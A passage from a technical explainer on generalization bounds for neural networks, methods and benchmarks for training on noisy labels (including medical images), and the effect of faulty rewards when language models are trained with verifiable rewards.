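2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each rule, allowing it to fail with probability δP(h). The true error of h then exceeds its training error by at most √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).
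3. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality therefore holds for every rule at once, including whichever one training selects.

The bound holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the training data, even one that isn't a correct belief. A poor choice of prior makes the bound loose.

One way to choose a prior is to fix a code that describes each rule in bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the description of h, the weights P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, and the result is a compression bound:

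true error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network of 10 million weights stored at 4 bits each has a penalty of about 17, so this bound is as useless as the VC bound. For a penalty of 10 percentage points, the network's description must fit in about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

When the sample is small, even a short description can bring a large penalty. Suppose a user tries out prompts for a language model on 100 labelled examples and keeps the best. If every prompt has the same prior weight, a prompt of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to describe, and the penalty is 105 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this case with more informative priors, which give some prompts more weight than others.

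PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution Q over networks. The resulting classifier draws its weights afresh from Q for each prediction. Its penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. This is zero when Q equals the prior and grows as Q moves away from it or becomes narrower. A slightly loosened version of the theorem is:

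true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(2(m − 1))).

A network gets a good bound if its weights can vary a lot without making its predictions worse, because Q can then be broad. In coding terms, each weight can then be recorded with very few digits.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

Dziugaite and Roy used this theorem to obtain what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained ordinary networks to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The prior was a bell curve centred on each network's random initial weights, which are fixed before any training data is used. Q was a bell curve centred on the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting Q's centre and widths to make the sum of training error and penalty as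 small as they could.

The results for a network with one layer of 600 units, trained once on true labels and once on random ones, were:

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Test error of the randomised network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | 135.2% |
| Upper bound on the VC dimension | 26 million | 26 million |

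The 16.1% bound for true labels comes from the sharper original theorem; the loosened inequality would give about 24.5%. Across six networks trained on true labels, with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. Unlike the VC dimension, the penalty differs between the true-label and random-label runs, which is necessary for explaining the results of the random-label experiment.

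The bound is a poor practical certificate, however, because it is about five times the measured error and applies to the randomised network, which makes more mistakes than the original. The usual calculation on MNIST's 10,000 test images bounds the error at around 3%.

### Bounds for language models

Language models present a further difficulty because the tokens in a text are not independent examples. Treating whole documents as the examples avoids this problem, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier document-level bounds required compressing the models more than 100-fold, which severely degraded their performance.

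Finzi and colleagues bound the loss per token, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a loss of about 11 nats. In their worked example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits, so describing the model takes about 0.1 nats per training token. The bound multiplies this by the 11 nats of a random guess, which gives about 1.2 nats, and smaller terms bring the total penalty to about 1.8. Adding this to a training loss of around 2 nats guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. This is far below 11, but it corresponds to choosing among about 45 tokens instead of 7.

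This guarantee covers only what would happen if each next token were redrawn while the preceding text stayed the same, so it doesn't apply to new contexts. Finzi and colleagues also caution that a bound on this loss may matter less than the quality of the text a model generates.

A shorter description of a network gives a better bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe a network in a length that doesn't depend directly on its number of parameters. The method trains a teacher network on real text and a student network on text that the student generates itself. At each step, the teacher determines which of the student's candidate texts to use. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so a list of the selections describes the student completely. Each selection takes few bits to record when the student and teacher nearly agree.

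For models trained with the standard ratio of text to parameters, the description takes about 1 bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit storage, even if such storage is assumed to lose no accuracy, and they improve as models grow. They apply to the student, not the teacher. Writing out the code would take impractically long, but calculating the bound requires only the code's length.

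The tightest results concern fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. If the existing model doesn't depend on the new data, it can be part of the prior, and only the change to it needs a description. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied RLVR, which trains a language model on rewards from an automatic check of its answers. They fine-tuned one model without restrictions, then trained a second to imitate it by adjusting only a very small number of values. The second model kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning. Its guaranteed accuracy on new problems was 9–51% above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning, and within 6–11% of the accuracy it actually reached. So the bounds establish that fine-tuning improved performance on problems outside the training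 set.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the method to models that check whether another model's answers are safe. One configuration adapts a model with 8 billion parameters by changing one 2-bit number in each of its 32 layers, plus a single 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. With 10,000 labelled examples, the compression bound would add about 6 percentage points to the training error, including the effect of the few extra bits that mark where the description ends. Lamb and colleagues found that the complexity of the adaptation affected the bounds more than the size of the model did.

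A test set of 10,000 examples still has a smaller margin, about 1.4 points. But the compression bound lets all the labelled examples be used for both training and certification, which matters when experts have to supply the labels. The bound also requires the original model to be independent of those examples. If the developer's training text included them, the guarantee doesn't hold, and a user who can't inspect that text has no way to tell.

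### What such a bound certifies

All these bounds limit the error on fresh data from the training distribution, measured against labels produced by the same process. A bound computed on one hospital's X-rays would therefore have remained true even though the network failed in Boston. Similarly, the bounds for the safety judges of Lamb and colleagues must be recalculated if the prompts or the model that answers them changes. For data from a different source, Zhu and colleagues use labelled examples from that source, to which the ordinary test-set inequality applies.

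The bounds treat label mistakes as part of the distribution, so they limit the error measured against the noisy labels. If the bound is 16% and random errors affect 10% of the labels, the formula for random classification noise gives a true error of at most (0.16 − 0.10)/0.8 = 7.5%. As with a test set, this correction requires a known noise rate and errors without a pattern, so it can't be applied to the "emphysema" labels of ChestX-ray14.

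Label noise also weakens the bounds for networks that fit every label. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that such a network must contain all the randomness in its labels. If random errors affect 20% of 50,000 yes-or-no labels, that randomness amounts to about 36,000 bits. The compression bound then has a penalty of at least 50 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The sharper theorem that Dziugaite and Roy used still gives an error bound of about 39%. These bounds therefore can't explain how a network could fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, if any network does.

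### Fitting wrong labels without harm

Some models provably fit wrong training labels and still predict accurately on fresh inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. Suppose a tenth of the training labels are wrong in the linear example with one signal feature. The wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, and the signal's contribution to the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. On a wrongly labelled training example, the signal contributes 0.4 towards the correct label, but the memorised noise features contribute 1 towards the wrong one, so the classifier reproduces every wrong label. On a fresh example, the noise features contribute almost nothing and the score is 0.4, give or take 0.1, so the classifier errs on fewer than one fresh input in 10,000.

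*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) worked out when this happens for linear models that predict a number. With more features than examples, many linear models fit the data exactly, and the theorem concerns the one with the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient descent started from zero finds this model. The theorem sorts the directions in which the inputs vary into k strong ones and a long tail of weak ones. Up to constants, fitting the noise adds

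(k/n + n/R) × the variance of the noise

to the squared error. Here n is the number of examples and R is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number if they all vary equally and is lower if a few dominate. With 10,000 examples, 50 strong directions and a million equal weak ones, the harm is about 1.5% of the noise variance. With only 20,000 weak directions it is about 50%, because the memorised noise has too few directions to spread over. The weak directions must also have a small total variance compared with n, or they would drown out the signal.

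The proof also assumes the noise is random given the input, so it doesn't cover labelling software that makes the same mistake for every patient of a certain type.

It is doubtful that real networks meet the condition on directions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all the proofs for neural networks need inputs with many more dimensions than there are examples. Each ChestX-ray14 image has about nine times as many pixels as there are images in the archive, but neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so the effective number of directions is much smaller than the number of pixels.

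*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that point to a middle case, in which many learning methods, including networks used in practice, overfit in a "tempered" way. Fitting the noise does harm that more data doesn't remove, but it doesn't ruin the predictions. For example, a rule that copies the label of the most similar training case makes mistakes on about 10% of new cases when it has unlimited data with 10% random label errors. The results of Zhang and colleagues with partly randomised labels fit this description, since the networks always reached zero training error while their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. *Deep lifts* (2026), a theoretical study of networks that fit corrupted data, likewise derives an error bound that levels off above zero when the noise rate is constant.

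The harm from noisy labels can also depend on when training stops. Networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples, and several methods for noisy labels use this order. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that earlier work gives no exact criterion for when fitting the remaining noise stops doing harm.

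## Common methods for training on noisy labels

People who train neural networks on data with noisy labels take an ordinary network and change its loss function, correct for the rates at which labels are flipped, or drop the examples whose labels look wrong. They rarely use the algorithms that theorems on noisy labels are about. There are theorems about some of the methods they do use, but these usually assume label errors much simpler than the ones annotators make.

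### Label errors in standard datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. Crowdsourced training labels can have much higher error rates. Wei and colleagues paid people to relabel the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates between 9.03% and 40.20% for the resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. The lowest rate comes from a vote among three annotators per photograph. One version of CIFAR-10N reaches about 40% because it deliberately uses a wrong label whenever any of the three annotators gave one.

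Wei and colleagues also found that labelling errors depend on the photograph. This is inconsistent with class-conditional noise, where the flip probability depends only on the true class, so a clear photograph of a cat is as likely to be labelled "dog" as a blurred one. In CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the annotators nearly all agree on most images, and their disagreements are concentrated in a minority.

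Human labels don't show what caused an error, so Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, made label noise with a known cause. They damaged each CIFAR-10 image in a chosen way, such as blur, fog or low contrast, and ran four trained networks on it. They used the prediction of one network, picked at random, as the label. For each image, they compared the distribution of the networks' predictions with the average distribution for its class. The two would always be the same under class-conditional noise, but they differed in all 45 settings tested.

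Islam and colleagues also compared their labels with the human labels in CIFAR-10H, using total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. At noise rates of 10–12%, the distance was 0.13 to 0.15 for two of their settings, compared with 0.18 for PL-IDN, an earlier benchmark whose errors come from poorly performing networks labelling undamaged images. People rarely disagree about these photographs, so any very noisy labels will be far from theirs, and the comparison is informative only when noise rates match. The settings closest to the human labels all used mild weather effects or mild digital faults.

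### Boosting

Boosting combines many weak rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, adds one rule at a time and gives more weight to the examples that the current vote misclassifies. On clean data, this provably drives the training error to zero as long as every new rule beats guessing by a fixed amount. On noisy data, the vote keeps disagreeing with the incorrect labels, so the weight on the mislabelled examples keeps growing.

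Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that even random classification noise can make this approach fail. Their theorem covers AdaBoost and every other booster that minimises a standard kind of convex loss, one that falls towards zero as the vote for the recorded label grows. For every such booster and every noise rate above zero, there is a dataset that the booster can learn from clean labels, but on which it gets at most 50% accuracy when trained with noisy ones. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights doesn't prevent this.

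A version of their dataset has two features, and the correct label is always "yes". A quarter of the inputs lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.01, 0.05) and half at (0.01, −0.01). The first feature is always positive, so a vote that uses only this feature is always right. AdaBoost computes a score a·x₁ + b·x₂ and tries to minimise the average of e^(−score) over examples labelled "yes" and e^(score) over those labelled "no". Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong:

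1. Each wrongly labelled copy of (1, 0) costs e^a, which keeps a at about 1.1.
2. With a this small, the first feature adds only 0.011 to the scores of the other inputs, so the booster can reduce its loss further by raising b.
3. Raising b increases the score at (0.01, 0.05) five times as fast as it lowers the score at (0.01, −0.01). The minimum is near b = 10.4, where the score at (0.01, −0.01) is about −0.09.

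AdaBoost's vote is therefore wrong on half of the inputs. Disagreement minimisation would choose the correct rule over AdaBoost's, since the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and AdaBoost's with 50%. The theorem doesn't rule out every convex loss. The convex loss that works for halfspaces with random noise and a margin keeps falling as points move farther onto the correct side, whereas a booster's loss levels off at zero. The dataset is artificial, so the result doesn't predict how AdaBoost will do on hospital records, but it does rule out a general guarantee.

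### Robust loss functions

A neural network for K classes outputs a probability u_i for each class i. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, −ln u_y, where y is the recorded label. This loss has no upper limit, so when the network confidently predicts the true class of a mislabelled example, the loss is very large and training pushes the network strongly towards the wrong label.

Robust losses weaken this push. The best-known theorem about them requires a symmetry condition, which Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, state as

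L(u, 1) + L(u, 2) + … + L(u, K) = C for every prediction u,

where C is a constant. Suppose the noise is symmetric, meaning that each label flips with probability η and is then equally likely to become any of the other K − 1 classes. For an input of class y, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L(u, y) + η(C − L(u, y))/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L(u, y) + ηC/(K − 1).

The noise multiplies the expected loss by a factor below one and adds a constant, just as random noise does to disagreement rates. With ten classes, the factor in front of L(u, y) is positive for any η below 90%, so the same network minimises the expected loss on noisy and clean labels. Mean absolute error, 2(1 − u_y), meets the condition because its sum over the classes is always 2(K − 1). Cross-entropy does not, because its sum grows without limit as any u_i approaches zero. Hu and Ma also describe a broader family, asymmetric losses,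 which tolerate noise that depends on the example if the correct label remains the most likely one for every input and the network is flexible enough to fit each input separately.

Mean absolute error is hard to train with. In a problem with 100 classes, an untrained network gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.01. The gradient with respect to that label's score then has size 0.99 for cross-entropy, but only 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, for mean absolute error. The small gradient protects the network from wrong labels but also slows its learning from correct ones. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − u_y^q)/q, where u_y is the probability given to the recorded label, is a compromise between the two losses. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error.

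More seriously, networks can still memorise wrong labels. Hu and Ma trained networks on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100N with generalised cross-entropy and with a combined loss that includes an asymmetric loss. In several noise settings, test accuracy rose quickly and later stalled or fell. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the expected loss over all the labels an input could receive. In the training set, each photograph has only one label, and a network that can memorise random labels can drive a robust loss to its minimum by reproducing every label, including the wrong ones.

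### Loss correction

If the flip rates are known, the learner can cancel the effect of the noise exactly. Natarajan and colleagues showed how in 2013 for two classes and class-conditional noise. Suppose a sick patient's label is wrong with probability a and a healthy patient's with probability b, where a + b < 1. The learner needs a corrected loss L* whose average over the noisy label equals the ordinary loss L on the true label:

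(1 − a)L*(sick) + a·L*(healthy) = L(sick)

b·L*(sick) + (1 − b)L*(healthy) = L(healthy)

Solving the two equations gives

L*(sick) = [(1 − b)L(sick) − a·L(healthy)]/(1 − a − b)

L*(healthy) = [(1 − a)L(healthy) − b·L(sick)]/(1 − a − b).

For example, let a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and let L be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the rule predicts "sick", the corrected loss is −0.5 when the label is also "sick" and 1.17 when it is "healthy". For a patient who is sick, these average to 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0, and for a healthy one they average to 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.17 = 1. The average corrected loss on a noisy sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true error.

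The correction requires more data. The two possible values of the corrected loss are 1/(1 − a − b) apart instead of 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples, about 2.8 times here. When a = b = η, this factor is 1/(1 − 2η)², the same as in the bounds for random classification noise.

The transition matrix T gives the probability T_ij that an example of class i receives label j. Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies T to the network's predictions. Suppose 70% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients are labeled "sick". If the network gives a patient an 80% chance of being sick, the predicted chance of a "sick" label is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%, and training compares this figure with the recorded label. If T is invertible, the data are unlimited and the network can represent the true class probabilities, the best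 fit to the noisy labels recovers those probabilities.

The user usually has to estimate T from the noisy labels, which is impossible without a further assumption. If 70% of the patients with a certain X-ray pattern are labeled "sick", they might all be sick with 30% of the labels wrong, or 70% might be sick with every label correct. A common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. The flip rates of a class can then be read directly from the noisy labels of its anchor points. T-Revision starts from approximate anchor points and adjusts the matrix during training. VolMinNet selects, among the matrices that fit the labels, the one that encloses the smallest volume.

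The correction also fails if the flip rate varies within a class. Suppose half of the patients in each class have clear X-rays, with 5% of labels wrong, and half have faint ones, with 45% wrong, so the average flip rate is 25% in both classes. A rule that is right on every clear X-ray and wrong on every faint one disagrees with 30% of the labels. Correcting with η = 0.25 gives an estimated error of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 10%, but the true error is 50%.

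### Selecting examples by their loss

Because networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, a mislabelled example usually has a larger loss early in training than a correctly labelled one. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, uses this difference to filter the data while training two networks:

1. Both networks compute their losses on the same small batch of examples.
2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest.
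3. Each network then trains on the examples that the other one selected.
4. The share of examples selected starts at 100% and falls to 1 − η over the first few epochs, or passes through the training data.

Exchanging the selections makes a network less likely to keep reinforcing its own mistakes. The user has to supply η, which is seldom known for real data.

DivideMix, from 2020, doesn't need the noise rate. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the distribution of losses and treats examples near the lower-loss curve as probably labeled correctly. It discards the labels of the other examples but still trains on their inputs through semi-supervised learning, using labels that its networks predict.

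Both methods select examples on the assumption that correct labels are easier to fit than wrong ones, which no general theorem guarantees. Correct labels in a rare class can be hard to fit because the network has seen few examples of that class. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, found this on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one of the seven classes is much larger than the rest. At a noise rate of 20%, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training and never classified an image from either class correctly. Its best overall accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 80.6% for plain cross-entropy training, which ignores the noise.

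### A benchmark on medical images

The DermaMNIST result is part of LNMBench, in which Ma and colleagues compared ten methods with plain training on seven medical datasets. They used three kinds of noise: symmetric flips, artificial errors that depend on the image, and the errors already present in real labels. Every method used a ResNet-50 network, and each result is an average of three runs.

Ma and colleagues generated errors that depend on the image by training a network on clean data and using its probabilities for the wrong classes to choose each wrong label. This makes the wrong labels plausible, but harder images are no more likely to be mislabeled, because the procedure draws each image's flip rate at random around a chosen average. When that average is 50%, an image with only one plausible wrong class receives that label about as often as the correct one. This is probably why the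 noise is harder to learn from than symmetric noise, which spreads the same proportion of errors over all the classes.

The table gives test accuracy on PathMNIST when half of the training labels are wrong. PathMNIST is a nearly balanced set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. "Peak" is the best accuracy during training, "chosen" is the accuracy at the point where the network's predictions best matched the noisy validation labels, and "final" is the average accuracy over the last few epochs. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is a robust loss that adds a second cross-entropy term with the label and prediction swapped.

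| Method | Symmetric: peak | Chosen | Final | Image-dependent: peak | Chosen | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| T-Revision | 91.2% | 87.2% | 52.4% | 74.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| SCE | 94.6% | 94.3% | 58.8% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% |

Co-teaching finishes training about 30 percentage points ahead of plain training on both kinds of noise. Under symmetric noise, plain training peaks higher than Co-teaching but then loses 41 points as it memorises the wrong labels. Co-teaching's advantage there comes entirely from avoiding that loss, which a user could also do by stopping plain training sooner.

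Comparing methods by their peak accuracy isn't realistic, because finding the peak requires clean test labels. The "chosen" columns use only noisy labels, and for plain training they come very close to the peak, as the theory of random noise predicts for symmetric flips. Half of the validation labels are wrong, but the noise preserves the ranking of the networks. The 41-point difference between the chosen network and the final one shrinks to roughly 18 points on the noisy labels, which is still easy to measure with the 10,004 validation images. When all methods are stopped this way under symmetric noise, plain training has a higher average accuracy than eight of the ten special methods, although a few of the differences are within the variation between runs.

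When label errors depend on the image, stopping early is no longer enough. Plain training peaks at 76.6%, while SCE, Co-teaching and DivideMix all exceed 90%. The symmetry theorem doesn't cover these errors, and Co-teaching and DivideMix have no comparable guarantee, so their success here is a strong argument for heuristic methods. T-Revision does worse than plain training, although its approach is sound for class-conditional noise with a known matrix. The gap is much larger on DermaMNIST with the same kind of noise, where T-Revision peaks at 35.7% and plain training at 69.6%.

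### Real medical labels

Three of the datasets in LNMBench have real errors in their training labels. DRTiD has 3,100 retinal photographs, with training labels from community healthcare workers and test labels from a consensus of experts. Kaggle DR+ is a larger retinal collection that ophthalmologists relabelled. CheXpert has training labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and test labels from eight radiologists. Each cell below gives the peak, chosen and final accuracy.

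| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.5 / 59.4 / 46.4% | 70.7 / 67.2 / 65.6% | 43.1 / 34.3 / 37.1% |
| T-Revision | 54.2 / 53.6 / 40.2% | 58.4 / 58.2 / 57.8% | 40.5 / 35.8 / 33.6% |
| SCE | 58.9 / 55.1 / 56.0% | 66.1 / 65.5 / 65.9% | 49.0 / 38.2 / 40.5% |
| Co-teaching | 48.2 / 36.9 / 38.3% | 62.9 / 62.8 / 62.4% | 37.2 / 35.8 / 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 53.6 / 52.7 / 41.1% | 67.4 / 67.4 / 54.0% | 33.6 / 33.6 / 21.2% |

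Plain training reaches a higher peak accuracy than all ten special methods on DRTiD and Kaggle DR+. Even in final accuracy, Co-teaching is behind plain training on all three datasets, although it has one of the two highest averages across the whole benchmark. A hospital that chose Co-teaching for its results on artificial noise would probably have done better with plain training.

Uneven class sizes explain part of this reversal. DISC, another method that selects and relabels examples, misclassified almost all DRTiD images except those of normal eyes. Ma and colleagues modified it, mainly by setting a separate selection threshold for each class, and its final accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2%, slightly higher than that of SCE, the best of the ten original methods by this measure. However, they designed the changes after seeing the failures on these datasets, so the improvement needs testing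 on others.

Noisy validation labels are also less reliable here for choosing a network. On DRTiD, the network chosen with them was within about two points of the peak and 13 points better than the final one. On CheXpert, the chosen network was nearly nine points below the peak and worse than the final one. One possible reason is the silent failure that Oakden-Rayner described, in which the training and validation labels contain the same software mistakes. A modest number of expert labels would help considerably. With 400 correctly labelled images, measured accuracy is within 6.8 points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence, which is enough to distinguish DRTiD's peak of 61.5% from its final 46.4%.

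### Equal noise rates, different results

LNMBench changes the images, the classes and the source of the errors together, so its results don't show which of them matters most. Islam and colleagues changed only the cause of the errors, keeping the photographs and the noise rate nearly constant. They trained networks on undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs with slightly under half of the labels wrong. Co-teaching was more accurate than plain training (65.8% against 63.3%) when the errors came from the poor networks of PL-IDN, but much less accurate (42.8% against 59.1%) when they came from networks labelling low-contrast copies of the images.

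The low-contrast errors were concentrated in one class. The labeling networks labeled so many dark shapes "cat" that the share of "cat" labels rose by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the images with that label showed a cat. A network trained on these labels can learn early to predict "cat" too often. Many wrong "cat" labels then have small losses, so Co-teaching keeps them and discards correct labels from other classes. The poor networks of PL-IDN spread their errors more evenly, and no class's share rose by more than 8 percentage points.

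DivideMix did badly on the low-contrast labels too, but its results are harder to interpret. It reached only 69.2% with 11% noise from PL-IDN, 15 points below plain training, which suggests that the version Islam and colleagues used was poorly tuned. They also ran these training experiments only on CIFAR-10. Even so, the Co-teaching results show that a user can't predict from the noise rate alone whether a method will help.

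### A bound for arbitrary noise

Shi and colleagues list the assumptions of twelve earlier methods. These assumptions include that the transition matrix is known, that a small clean dataset is available, and that models learn correct labels first. Their own method, Conformal Margin Risk Minimization (CMRM), adds a term to any existing loss, and their theorem about it allows any kind of label noise.

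The method starts from the margin of each example, which is the network's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other class. A label with probability 0.7 whose closest rival has 0.2 has a margin of 0.5, while a label with probability 0.1 whose rival has 0.8 has a margin of −0.7. In each batch, CMRM finds a threshold τ such that a chosen fraction α of the margins, usually between 5% and 25%, lie below it. The added term rewards larger margins, giving each example the weight

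1/(1 + e^(−(margin − τ)/temp)),

where temp controls how sharply the weight changes around τ. Shi and colleagues set it to 1, so the change is gradual. With τ = −0.3, the two labels above get weights of 0.69 and 0.40.

The theorem bounds the margin risk on clean data, which is minus the average margin over the examples whose margin is at least τ. This risk is at most its training counterpart plus, up to constants and logarithms,

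complexity of the class + 1/√s + δ_w + α + temp.

Here s is the batch size and δ_w is the average distance between the noisy and clean label distributions for the same input. The theorem holds for arbitrary noise because δ_w measures how much harm the noise does. If any two different classes are at distance 1 and each input has one correct label, δ_w is the average flip rate. A user can't calculate δ_w from noisy labels alone because its definition depends on the unknown clean labels.

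The bound is also too weak to use at the settings in the experiments. The proof doubles δ_w, which gives 0.4 when 20% of the labels are wrong. The term for temp adds at least 0.86 when temp is 1, and α = 0.15 brings the total to 1.41, before counting the batch size and the complexity of the network. Even if the training risk were −1, the lowest possible value, the bound would allow a clean risk of 0.41. At that risk, the correct label's probability is on average 0.41 below that of the most probable wrong label, across the examples counted. The risk excludes examples below τ, which include the network's most confident mistakes.

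The experiments support CMRM better than the theorem does. Shi and colleagues added it to four standard losses on three image datasets with 20% artificial noise, and accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by between 0.02 and 3.39 percentage points, with an average of 1.58. On CIFAR-100, more than 78% of the examples that CMRM weighted below 0.5 had wrong labels, compared with 20% of all examples. CMRM also did not reduce accuracy when the labels were clean.

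In 2024, Zhu, Zhang, Gangrade and Scott proposed a much simpler method, which trains only a linear classifier, as if every label were correct, on features from a network already trained on other images. With features from DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, this reached 95.7% accuracy on the version of CIFAR-10N in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong. Adding CMRM raised accuracy to 97.2%. A linear classifier on fixed features has far fewer adjustable weights than a full network, so it is much less able to memorise individual errors. But the features must already separate the classes well, and such features are likely to be easier to find for everyday photographs than for X-rays. The method also offers no protection against consistent mistakes like those in the "emphysema" labels of ChestX-ray14.

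## Noisy rewards in language model training

Developers train language models in mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. A wrong reward distorts training much as a wrong label would. But because the model generates its own training examples, a wrong reward early in training can also change the answers it generates and trains on later.

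### How rewards change the model

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker compares each answer with a reference answer, or runs a program against a set of tests. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
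4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the question has no effect. Many versions also restrain the updates. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

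A reward can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong or because the checker makes a mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, for example when the model writes "0.5" and the reference has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Program tests accept wrong answers more often, since a faulty program passes if no test covers its fault. Language models used as checkers also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved an answer that was just a single colon.

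The false-positive rate ρ0 is the probability that a wrong answer passes, and the false-negative rate ρ1 is the probability that a right answer fails.

### The claim that wrong answers are good enough

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on correct rewards and on several kinds of faulty reward. Training with correct reference answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with wrong reference answers raised it by 24.1 points, and training with random rewards by 21.4. Rewarding the model just for putting its final answer in the required box raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

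The gain from random rewards is the most surprising, because they carry no information about which answers are right. On average, right and wrong answers have the same advantage, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. If clipping stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% in one update, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a token with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and strengthening that habit could raise its score even with random rewards.

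Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that the model had already seen. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without previously seen problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that several RLVR papers, including this one, report scores that differ from standard evaluations of the same models. If the starting score was too low, part of the gain is an artefact. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. They also note that in the original experiments Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse,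 and that most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

### Right answers among the wrong ones

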